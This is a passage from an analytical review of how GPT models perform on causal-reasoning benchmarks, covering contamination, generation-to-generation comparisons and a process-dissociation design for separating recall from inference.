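GPT-5.4 did no better than a random graph. The PC algorithm drew few arrows, most of them correct, while the language models drew too many. Giving the models statistical tools often made them decline to draw arrows rather than run more useful experiments.

These results contrast sharply with GPT-5.2's scores in *CausaLab*, but the tasks are different. A single experiment shows exactly how much one property affects another when there is no noise, whereas with noise a model has to decide whether a difference is real. PC's statistical tests can handle that problem, but it is difficult to solve by reading a list of numbers. Deb and colleagues describe their results as an audit and calibration of the test, partly because a random graph scores so well on it.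 The exact ranking may therefore change.

These results are evidence of weak inference from noisy data, at least in this set-up. They also show that a model can fail without repeating anything from its training data.

### When the model already has the equations

Other invented tests give the model the whole causal system and only require it to work out what follows. In Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), *CauSim*, the system is a computer program with up to ten variables. The model has to correctly work out the value of every variable after an intervention, or what the values would have been if something had been different. Some systems use four-letter nonsense names and others use medical terms.

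| Model | Nonsense systems | Medical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained on nonsense systems | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

GPT-5.5 may have scored 16 points higher on medical systems because their names were familiar. But the medical systems differ from the others in more than wording, unlike the systems in the renaming tests, so they may also be easier. The untrained Qwen models did better on them too. Astorga and colleagues also caution that the models didn't have equal amounts of computation, so GPT-5.5 might score higher with more.

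The effect of training is more informative. Practice on nonsense systems, which contained no medical facts, raised the small Qwen model's score on medical systems from 18.3% to 31.1%. The model can't have memorised the answers, so it must have learned something about tracing effects through a system and applied it to new variables.

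## Comparisons across GPT model generations

Newer GPT models usually score higher than older ones on the same causal test. They may reason better about causes, but they have also learned more causal facts, and the test may have been online long enough to enter their training data. These factors tend to change together from one model to the next, so we can't tell from a higher score which of them caused it.

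A few comparisons avoid part of this problem. A test published after both models finished training can't be in either model's training data. Researchers can also test one model with and without time to reason, which keeps the training data the same.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4 on causal chains

Zečević and colleagues gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 a set of 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" The chains had up to ten variables, and some questions listed the links out of order or left out the start or end of the chain. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got 100%. On 15 similar questions with words instead of letters, GPT-3 got 33% and GPT-4 got 87%. Six of those 15 used only invented words, such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and GPT-4 got all six right while GPT-3 got none.

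The researchers suspected contamination in the questions with letters because an earlier version of their paper was already online, and they had sent their questions to OpenAI under terms that allowed the company to use them. They didn't raise the same suspicion about the questions with words, where the improvement was just as large, so contamination probably isn't the whole explanation.

GPT-3's results support the same conclusion. It also got all 20 questions right when the prompt included four or six worked examples with different variable names, although it was too old to have trained on those questions. The examples gave it reasoning to copy, as Zečević and colleagues point out, and showed it what form the answer should take. The form may have been a large part of GPT-3's difficulty without examples, since always answering "yes" would have scored 75%.

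An older model can fail to use knowledge it has. GPT-3 answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When the prompt added that most people give this answer, it correctly responded that they weigh the same. So a newer model may score higher partly because it needs less prompting to use knowledge that the older one also had.

### Recovering graphs one pair at a time

Zečević and colleagues also asked about every pair of variables in six small graphs, in both directions and with five wordings. They supplied no data. By their account GPT-4 was just "as bad" as GPT-3 at this, but the two usual scores disagree:

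| Graph | GPT-3: F1 | GPT-4: F1 | GPT-3: SHD | GPT-4: SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Health | 0.47 | 0.55 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Driving | 0.11 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Recovery | 0.27 | 0.63 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Cancer | 0.35 | 0.51 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

GPT-4's F1 was higher than GPT-3's on all five graphs, but its SHD was better only on Driving. The altitude graph, which has a single arrow from altitude to temperature, shows why. The averages imply that GPT-3 drew the correct arrow for one wording and nothing for the other four. GPT-4 drew only the correct arrow for one wording, nothing for another, and arrows in both directions for the other three.

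Those three were presumably the wordings that don't specify a direction, such as "Are X and Y causally related?" Answering yes for both orders of X and Y is correct for such questions, but the scoring counts it as one true arrow and one false one, which gives an SHD of 1, the same as drawing no arrow. GPT-4 therefore improved more than its SHD suggests, though some of its gain in F1 came from saying yes more often.

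The sixth graph was Earthquake, in which two neighbours phone about an alarm. The researchers didn't score GPT-4 on this graph because it replied that it had no information about whether John or Mary would call. Yet in the recall probes, GPT-4 had listed the whole network when given its name. It had also listed all of Cancer's arrows in those probes, but scored only 0.51 on that graph in this test. The probes and this test may have used different versions of GPT-4, but the results suggest that a model can memorise a graph and still not retrieve it when asked about two of its variables.

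### GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo on the bnlearn networks

*CausalBN-Bench* covers more networks and three GPT models. Zhou and colleagues set three tasks: deciding whether two variables are correlated, whether they are directly connected (ignoring the arrow's direction), and whether they are causally related. The GPT models' F1 scores for the last task, when asked directly about each pair, were:

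| Network | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Earthquake | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sachs | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Survey | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Child | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Insurance | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Water | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Mildew | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Alarm | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Barley | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
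| Hailfinder | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Hepar II | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Win95PTS | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

GPT-4-Turbo had the highest average, but the gap was small. Across five wordings of the question, the GPT models' average F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, so the wording mattered at least as much as the model.

On the five networks that appear most often in this literature (Asia, Cancer, Child, Insurance and Alarm), the newer models didn't improve. The averages are 0.54, 0.53 and 0.54, while on the other nine networks they rise from 0.44 to 0.48 to 0.50. If the newer models had gained by memorising famous graphs, their scores should have risen on the first five. GPT-4 could recite far more of Alarm's nodes than GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher on Alarm.

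The GPT models' scores are low. Several small open models got exactly 25% of the questions right on Asia and 6% on Alarm, almost certainly because they always answered yes. If so, always answering no would get 75% on Asia and 94% on Alarm. The GPT models got only 69% to 74% on Asia and 69% to 81% on Alarm. The F1 scores are best compared only with one another, because they seem to follow an unusual definition. Always answering yes on Asia should give an F1 score of 0.40, but the paper reports 0.25.

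Zhou and colleagues also asked whether A causes B directly or through something else, and whether the two share a cause or an effect. According to their summary, GPT-4 did best on small networks, GPT-3.5-Turbo on medium ones and GPT-4-Turbo on large ones. Their detailed scores support only the claim about large networks. GPT-3.5-Turbo has the highest average score on small networks (0.45, against 0.41 for both others), and GPT-4-Turbo has the highest on medium ones (0.40, against 0.36 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.35 for GPT-4).

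Even these averages are doubtful. All three models' scores on Alarm, Water and Hailfinder match their scores on the direct questions to four decimal places, as does GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on Survey. The questions were different, so this can hardly be a coincidence, and someone may have copied the numbers by mistake. Without these four networks, the models score almost the same on small networks, at 0.40 to 0.41, and GPT-4-Turbo scores slightly higher than the others on the rest.

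The other tasks don't show a large jump between generations either. GPT-4-Turbo led at identifying correlations. For direct connections, the average F1 was 0.33 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.35 for GPT-4 and 0.39 for GPT-4-Turbo, but Meta's much smaller LLaMA-7B averaged 0.54. All three GPT models got every question right about chains of up to 26 letters, but the correct answer was always yes, so a model could get full marks without following the chain.

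None of these experiments tests for contamination. Zhou and colleagues kept the test pairs out of their worked examples and fine-tuning data, but the models may have learned those pairs earlier. The fine-tuning results give some idea of how much exposure can matter. After training on other pairs from the same networks, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.40, slightly above the 0.39 that GPT-4-Turbo scored without such training.

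### Meaningless names and added data

Some networks have variable names that mean nothing to an outsider. Zhou and colleagues give "s2251" as an example from Water. When they replaced names with clearer ones, such as "Visiting to Asia" for "Asia", scores generally rose but barely changed on Water and Mildew. They conclude that the models rely on what the names mean.

GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.57 on Mildew and 0.50 on Water, whose labels are meaningless, compared with 0.50 on Child and 0.47 on Alarm. If GPT models relied only on the meaning of labels, they should have done worst on Mildew and Water. GPT-4-Turbo might have memorised the graphs under these labels. It might also have answered no for nearly every pair it didn't recognise, which works well when few pairs are connected. Its accuracy on Mildew was 91%, and always answering no would have given 93%. Testing the same networks with new, equally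 meaningless labels would help to separate these explanations.

Zhou and colleagues also varied what the prompt contained. Besides the names alone, they tried adding encyclopaedia text about the variables, 500 rows of data, or both. GPT-3.5-Turbo could handle the data only for the smallest networks. The table gives GPT-4-Turbo's F1:

| Network | Names | Names and text | Names and data | All three |
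|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Insurance | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Alarm | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Mildew | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Water | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Hailfinder | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Adding the text made almost no difference compared with the direct questions. These are the fairer baseline because the question in the printed prompts with text and data is also whether two variables are causally related. The paper reports larger gains because it compares the longer prompts with the structure questions, which had lower scores. On Asia, for example, that comparison makes the text appear to raise F1 from 0.35 to 0.58.

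Data alone slightly raised the scores on Asia, Insurance and Alarm but lowered them on Mildew, Water and Hailfinder. Unlike a statistical algorithm, GPT-4-Turbo seems to have needed recognisable names to benefit from the data, which suggests that it did little causal inference from the data itself.

The improvement on Asia could also have come from recall. The researchers told the model that the data rows belonged to "the Bayesian network named Asia", which is the kind of name that recall probes use. They didn't test the same data without the name.

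Even with the best prompt, GPT-4-Turbo made many errors. Its structural Hamming distance (SHD) was 8 on Asia, the same as for a graph with no arrows, and 88 on Alarm, nearly twice as high as for a graph with no arrows. The PC algorithm scored 8 on Asia and 36 on Alarm.

### Two causes of one effect

In the structure questions, the GPT models did worse on colliders, where two variables share an effect, than on chains, with an average F1 of 0.37 compared with 0.49. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) studied colliders in more detail. It compared answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model with those that 48 undergraduates had given to the same questions in an earlier experiment.

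Each question describes a small invented world, such as one where high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The question gives the states of some of the variables, and the answer is a number from 0 to 100 for how likely another variable is to be in a particular state.

Suppose each cause is present half the time, independently of the other, and the effect occurs whenever at least one is present. The effect then occurs in three of the four equally likely combinations, and urbanisation is present in two of those three, so someone who knows only that the effect occurred should give urbanisation a probability of 2/3. If they learn that interest in religion is low, the probability of urbanisation should fall to 1/2, because low interest already explains the effect. This drop is known as explaining away. If interest in religion is normal, urbanisation must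 be the cause, so its probability rises to 1. When nothing is known about the effect, learning about one cause should not change the probability of the other.

GPT-3.5 correctly judged that causes make their effect more likely, but most of its other answers made little sense. It treated the two causes as evidence for each other, an error that people also make but less strongly. When the effect was absent, it still rated the likelihood of the causes between 40 and 90.

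GPT-4o correctly treated the causes as independent, and it gave them low ratings when the effect was absent. It sharply raised its rating of one cause when the other was absent but lowered it only slightly when the other was present, so it showed weak explaining away.

To measure how coherent the answers were, Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal model to them:

P(effect) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·C₁ + w·C₂ + b)))

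C₁ and C₂ are 1 when a cause is present and −1 when it is absent. The strength of the causes, w, the background influence, b, and the share of cases in which each cause is present all come from the fit. The average fitted values imply the following chances of the effect:

| | Neither cause | One cause | Both causes | Correlation between answers and fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23% | 71% | 95% | 0.77 |
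| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 85% | 95% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 79% | 99% | 0.88 |

A high correlation means that a model's answers fit together like those of someone reasoning from one causal graph. It doesn't show that the answers are right, because each fit uses that model's own answers and the story never specifies how strong the causes are. By this measure, GPT-4o was more consistent than the undergraduates, and GPT-3.5 was much less consistent than they were.

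Recall probably doesn't explain this improvement. The stories came in versions that reversed the labels, so that high urbanisation caused high mobility in one and low mobility in another. A remembered fact that helped in one version would mislead in another. GPT-4o could have read about the earlier experiment, but if it had copied the people's answers, it would also have copied their mistake about independence. It probably did learn from its training text that separate causes are independent, but applying that rule to a new story is still inference.

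The comparison covers only one kind of graph. The models had to reply with just a number, and GPT-3.5 might have done better if it could have written out its reasoning first. The undergraduates answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their answers towards the middle.

### CLadder scores before and after its release

Clarke and colleagues made the longest comparison, running GPT models from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.6 on their newly generated CLadder questions. None of the comparisons here includes the current GPT-6 series. The table also shows results for two of the ten question types, explaining away (which concerns colliders) and deterministic counterfactuals.

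| Model | All questions | Explaining away | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.5% | 40.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0% | 72.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 70.6% | 76.4% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 75.6% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 92.3% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 78.8% | 93.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 81.4% | 97.4% | 70.1% |
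| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 97.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 91.7% | 98.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 94.7% | 98.3% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.5% | 98.3% | 93.4% |

CLadder came out in December 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo's training data ended in September 2021, and this version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, so neither could have learned CLadder's patterns from the published questions. Yet the score rose by 15.5 points between them, the largest rise between successive rows without reasoning in the main GPT line. Little of this rise comes from comparing two percentages, the shortcut that works for questions about average treatment effects, because the scores without those questions would still be about 53% and 67%.

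This is the clearest evidence in these comparisons that a newer GPT model did better for a reason other than exposure to the test. But GPT-4 may have been better at arithmetic or at following long questions, so the result doesn't show that it used the causal graph.

CLadder's questions may be in the later models' training data, but the scores don't jump after its release. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4, although its training data may also have ended too early to include the questions. GPT-5.5 with reasoning did about as well on the new questions as on four published sets. It would probably have done better on the published sets if it had memorised their answers, but it could still have learned patterns that the new and published questions share.

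Such patterns don't explain the rise after GPT-4 well. If they did, the gains should be largest on the question types where Clarke and colleagues' random forest did well using surface features. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning, scores did rise by about 25 points on explaining away, where the forest did well, and by only 5 on deterministic counterfactuals, where it did no better than guessing. But they rose by only 2 points on correlation questions, where the forest did nearly as well as on explaining away. The largest gain, from 38% to 95%, was on backdoor adjustment, where the forest did poorly, though that type has only 74 questions, so its scores are less precise.

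Models from the same series can also differ widely. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and also scored below the GPT-4 of 2023. If Luna and Sol were trained on much the same public text, the availability of CLadder can't explain the gap between them by itself, though one may have retained more of it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini differed even more on the invented laboratories, whose graphs could not have been in either model's training data.

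Reasoning made the most difference on deterministic counterfactuals. Without it, scores have barely improved since GPT-4, which got 67%, and most later models did worse than that. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 62% to 89%, GPT-5.5's from 70% to 94% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 72% to 93%. Each comparison uses the same model, so newly learned facts or leaked questions can't account for the gain. The extra steps most likely helped the models trace the consequences of a change through a set of rules, which these questions require, though more thinking time can also help a model remember something.

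## How to design an evaluation that separates recall from inference

Comparing GPT generations does not settle whether the models answer by recall, shortcuts or inference. A researcher can narrow down the possibilities by writing several versions of each question, chosen so that a model's answers would differ depending on which of the three it used.

### One question in several versions

Suppose the question is whether hospital treatment for an infection makes people more or less likely to be ill a month later. The invented numbers are the same as in the xacx and qelp example:

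| Share still ill after a month | Not treated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 30% | 20% |
| Severe cases | 80% | 70% |
| Everyone | 42% | 66% |

In the familiar version, severe illness sends people to hospital, so severity is a confounder and treatment lowers the risk by 10 points. In the reversed version, hospitals treat people at random, and treatment can make the illness severe, perhaps because patients catch a second infection on the ward. Treatment then raises the risk by 24 points.

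A model that recalls that hospitals help people will answer "less likely" to both versions, and one that only compares 42% with 66% will answer "more likely" to both. Only a model that uses the causal graph will get both right.

The other changes also separate the three, though less sharply:

| Change to the question | Recall | Shortcut | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up names | falls to guessing | same answer | same answer |
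| Structure reversed, familiar names | keeps the old answer, now wrong | keeps the old answer if the pattern is still there | gives the new answer |
| Needed information removed | same answer | same answer if the pattern is still there | can't determine the answer |
| Whole system invented | falls to guessing | beats guessing if the pattern is still there | does as well as on familiar systems of equal difficulty |

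Removing information is the hardest change to interpret, because a model may be able to infer the missing part from the rest of the question, as was often possible in CLadder. Offering "cannot be determined" as an answer helps, as does including complete questions for which that answer is wrong.

Reversing an arrow while keeping the numbers also makes it possible to prevent a model from beating chance by only comparing the overall percentages. This shortcut gives the same answer in both versions of a question, but the correct answer changes, so the shortcut is right in exactly one version. If that is the familiar version for half of the questions and the reversed version for the other half, a model that relies on the shortcut will score 50% on each version, the same as guessing.

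### Estimating recall and inference

The scores on the two versions give a simple estimate of how much a model recalls and how much it infers. Let r be the share of questions it answers by recall, and i the probability that it infers the answer to a question it doesn't recall. If it can do neither, it guesses and is right half the time, so its accuracy on the questions it doesn't recall is i + (1 − i)/2, or (1 + i)/2.

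Recall gives the right answer when the structure is the familiar one and the wrong answer when the structure contradicts it:

Accuracy on familiar structures = r + (1 − r)(1 + i)/2

Accuracy on contradictory structures = (1 − r)(1 + i)/2

An evaluation can separate recall from inference by using two sets of two-choice questions, one where the remembered causal fact gives the right answer and one where it gives the wrong answer. If the model relies on recall equally often in both sets, the difference in accuracy between them is r, the share of questions it answers by recall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 85% on the first set and 45% on the second. Then r is 0.40. The model answers the other 60% of questions without recall, and its accuracy on those is 0.45/0.60, or 75%. If it correctly infers the answer to a share i of those questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy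 on them is (1 + i)/2. Since (1 + i)/2 = 0.75, i is 0.50.

Made-up names leave nothing to recall, so the model should score 75% on renamed questions. With 100 questions in each version, chance alone could plausibly move the score ten points from this prediction, but with 500 that would be unlikely.

The psychologist Larry Jacoby used the same algebra to study human memory in his process-dissociation procedure, published in 1991 and described in *Attention, memory and consciousness* (Balota, 2026). In one experiment, people read some words or solved them as anagrams, and then heard others. They had to answer "old" to any word from earlier in the "inclusion" test, but only to words they had heard in the "exclusion" test.

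Someone who recollects reading a word will accept it in the first test and reject it in the second, while someone who only finds it familiar will accept it in both. If I is the rate at which people accept the words they read in the first test, and E is the rate in the second, recollection is R = I − E. Familiarity is F = E/(1 − R), the formula *Recognition memory in amnestic-mild cognitive impairment* uses in its version of the test. If I is 0.85 and E is 0.45, R is 0.40 and F is 0.75, the same figures as before.

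Jacoby also checked whether he could change one estimate without changing the other. Distracting people lowered their recollection but barely affected familiarity. Balota cites a review of 20 studies in which such manipulations changed, on average, the recollection estimate by 0.24 and the familiarity estimate by 0.002. A similar check for language models would be to fine-tune an open model on statements of the familiar relations, which should raise r but not i. Giving the model more time to reason should mainly raise i. If the two estimates always moved together, they probably wouldn't be measuring separate things.

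### Does recall or inference come first?

The formulas assume that a GPT model infers only when it doesn't recall the answer, but it might instead recall only when inference fails. *Testing Models of Cognition and Action* (Miles, Brett and colleagues, 2023) compares two corresponding models of human decisions, one in which the automatic response wins a conflict and one in which deliberate control wins. It shows that both can fit the data equally well over a wide range of values. Here, that range covers every case in which a GPT model that doesn't recall the answer does at least as well as guessing.

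The invented scores of 85% and 45% fit either order:

| | Recall first | Inference first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by recall | 40% | 40% |
| Answers by inference | 30% | 30% |
| Guesses | 30% | 30% |
| Predicted score on renamed questions | 75% | 65% |

If the model tries recall before inference, it could also have inferred half of the answers it recalled. Without familiar names, it would then infer 50% of all answers and guess the rest. If the model tries inference first, it has already failed to infer the answers it recalls, so without familiar names it would infer only 30% and guess 70%. The renamed questions therefore help to show what the model could do without its memory, as well as checking the arithmetic.

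A score of 65% could also mean that the model tries recall before inference and that strange words lower its score by ten points. To rule this out, the researcher can add a version with ordinary but unrelated words, like CLadder's anti-commonsense questions.

Several other assumptions can fail:

- **Recall is equally common in both versions.** A model may notice that a story contradicts what it knows and read it more carefully. If that halved recall from 0.40 to 0.20 on the contradictory questions, the model would score 60% on them, and the estimate of r would be only 0.25.
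- **Recall and inference are independent.** Suppose half of the relations are well known, and the model recalls 70% of these and could infer 90%. For the obscure half, both figures are 10%. The model would score 79% and 39%, which gives the correct average for r (0.40) but puts i at 0.30 when the true average is 0.50. Separate estimates for well-known and obscure relations would avoid most of this error.
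- **There are no other routes to the answer.** If the researcher changes the numbers as well as the arrow, a shortcut may follow the new answer and look like inference. If the shortcut always agrees with the familiar answer, it will look like recall.
- **Guesses are right half the time.** A model that tends to answer "yes" will break this assumption unless "yes" is correct equally often in each version.

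Psychologists have had the same argument about independence. As Balota recounts, Curran and Hintzman found that Jacoby's two estimates were correlated, and Jacoby and Shrout replied that averaging over people or test items can by itself produce such correlations.

The formulas also treat recall as all or nothing. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) describes reasoning and memorisation as two ends of a spectrum. The results from the fictitious Wikipedia articles also suggest that recall is a matter of degree, since familiar details helped models even though their wrong answers rarely matched the original facts. An r of 0.40 is therefore best read as the size of the advantage that familiar structures give a model, not as a count of the facts it recalled.

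### Comparing generations on public and private questions

To find out whether a newer model gained from seeing a test, a researcher can compare its gain on public questions with its gain on private ones of equal difficulty. These numbers are invented:

| | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Private questions | 58% | 70% | 12 points |

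The 12 points can't come from exposure to the private questions. The extra 13 points on the public questions probably reflect exposure, if the two sets are equally hard and neither model is close to a perfect score. *CoEval* (2026) reports an extreme case: a model with half a billion parameters memorised 200 public science questions and outranked GPT-4o mini on them, but fell behind it on new questions.

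The private questions have to be new problems, because rewording the public ones isn't enough. Opoku and Banahene (2026) showed this in *CleanScore* by training four open models on the original wording of 100 maths questions. Accuracy was 25 points higher on the leaked wording than on questions that had not leaked, and 19 points higher on paraphrases that the models had never seen. Comparing the original questions with reworded ones would therefore have found only 6 of the 25 points, missing an estimated 76% of the effect. That estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 50% to 113%, but missing even half of the effect would be a serious problem for tests that rely on rewording.

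*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, so a leaked set and a clean set may differ in difficulty from the start. The simplest way to match their difficulty is to write all the questions together and publish a random half. For a test that is already public, Opoku and Banahene suggest measuring how much rewriting alone changes scores on unpublished questions, then allowing for the possibility that this effect is somewhat different on the public test.

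Researchers who can train a model can use a stronger design, in which each question is familiar to one copy of the model and new to another. *LeakScale* (2026) did this by training one copy on half of a test and the other copy on the other half, so differences in difficulty cancelled out. However, this measures the effect of deliberate extra training, not of web text that happened to be in a GPT model's training data.

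Comparing models by training cutoff is a poor way to separate recall from inference, because models too old to have seen a test are usually weaker as well. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found a stable effect of contamination only by using a test released in the middle of the range of cutoffs, so that the models that could have seen it overlapped in ability with those that couldn't.

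Public and private scores can also agree. *GIM* (2026) estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately from public and private questions, and the two estimates correlated at about 0.97. No model stood out as having an advantage only on the public questions. This comparison might still miss an advantage that all the models shared equally, because it could just make the public questions look easier.

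Even a private question set rules out only earlier exposure to the questions. The newer model may still have gained 12 points by learning more medicine. The researcher can test this by writing familiar and contradictory versions of the private questions and estimating r and i for each generation. A rise in i would suggest better inference, and a rise in r would suggest greater use of familiar causal knowledge.

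### What a private test leaves open

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which information about the answers can reach a model. Keeping the test private closes only the first:

| Type | Example from causal questions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the test's graph is in the training text | keep the test private |
| Derivative | the graph is private, but the papers behind it are in the training text | use questions that combine several sources |
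| Temporal | the model must predict which gene causes a disease, but trained on text from after the discovery | ask about something still unknown at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | the question is new but follows a familiar template | vary the template and compare scores |
| Acquired | the model finds the answer online during the test | cut off web access and check the logs |

The temporal type requires knowing each model's training cutoff. *SoundnessBench* (2026) sets a good example by planning to publish a source for each model's cutoff and excluding models without one from claims that depend on the date.

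For the distributional type, experts disagree about whether to release the program that generates the questions. Nwadike and colleagues recommend releasing it and keeping only the random seeds secret, which are the numbers that determine which questions it produces. As CLadder showed, new seeds don't remove the patterns that the program creates in its questions, and keeping the program secret makes those patterns harder for outsiders to find. A reasonable compromise is to let a few outside researchers inspect the program while the test is in use, and to publish it when the test is retired.

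Researchers should also run each question several times, with small changes in wording, because GPT-5.2's answer to a CLadder question could change with a single word. Questions about the same story are not independent, so Tighidet and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling whole documents. They also recommend reporting the change in the error rate alongside the gap in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell only 3.4 points on their fictitious articles, but its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, 1.78 times as high.

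Any probe for memorisation needs the same private questions as a control. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) flagged 73% of a sample of public exam questions as memorised by GPT-4o. For most of these, GPT-4o had filled in a missing word from the question. A missing word is often easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, and we can't tell how often GPT-4o guessed without a comparison to private questions. In a separate sample of 100 questions, GPT-4o did no worse when the wording became less direct.

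Finally, a report should specify how the researchers ran the model, including how much reasoning it could do. Angulo and colleagues had two people check 41 evaluation documents and found this information in only 13%. The figure is rough because the two often disagreed about how to classify a document, but the omission is clearly common. It matters a lot for causal questions because GPT models answer them much better when given time to reason.

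### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Nwadike and colleagues argue that correct answers alone are weak evidence of reasoning, and that researchers should also check the steps a model writes down. They propose two scores. The step validity rate is the average share of steps that are correct. The verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is correct.

For the familiar version of the hospital question, a model might write:

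1. Severity affects both treatment and recovery.
2. So one should compare equally severe cases.
3. Treatment lowers the risk by 20 points in both groups.
4. So treatment makes people less likely to be ill.

The answer is right, but the third step should be 10 points. The solution therefore has a step validity rate of 3/4 and doesn't count as verified. The step scores also show that the model got the graph right but made a subtraction error, which can't be seen from the final answer alone. A program can check all four steps if the model has to give its graph, formula and numbers in a fixed format. Nwadike and colleagues regard a rubric applied by another language model as weaker evidence.

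Correct reasoning steps don't prove that the model used them to reach its answer. The answer may be determined before the model writes the steps, and Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave the same answers even after researchers edited or shortened the reasoning. They therefore suggest changing a step that should affect the answer and recording how often the answer changes as expected.

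In the hospital example, the researcher could replace the first step with "Treatment affects severity" and let the model continue. If it relies on that step, it should now conclude that treatment makes people more likely to be ill. But a model might correct the new step because it contradicts the question, and the score would count this as a failure. Outsiders usually can't edit the hidden reasoning of closed GPT models, but they can edit that of open ones such as GPT-OSS.

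Nwadike and colleagues treat such imperfect explanations as a problem to measure and reduce, not as a reason to ignore what models write. That seems right, but explanations can't replace the matched questions, because a model could recite a valid worked solution from a textbook. If the model also gives valid steps and the right answer after the causal arrow changes, it is much less likely to be reciting.

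### When the difference matters in practice

For some purposes, recall is enough. A doctor who wants a list of the known causes of breathlessness needs the list to be accurate and complete, and whether the model recalled or derived it matters little. The best test for this use is a set of familiar, true relations, on which the invented model scored 85%.

Recall is much less useful for a new treatment, because the training text can't contain results that nobody had yet obtained. The model may remember how similar drugs work, and that could suggest what to look for, but someone has to infer the new drug's effect from trial data and assumptions. The same applies to an unfamiliar system, such as a factory with its own arrangement of pumps and valves. Scores on renamed and invented systems are a better guide in these cases, and the hypothetical model would get 65% or 75%, depending on whether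 inference or recall comes first.

The most dangerous cases are those that look familiar but work differently. In a hospital where treatment spreads a second infection, a model that relies on recall would confidently give the harmful advice to treat. The invented model scored 45% on such questions, below the 50% expected from guessing.
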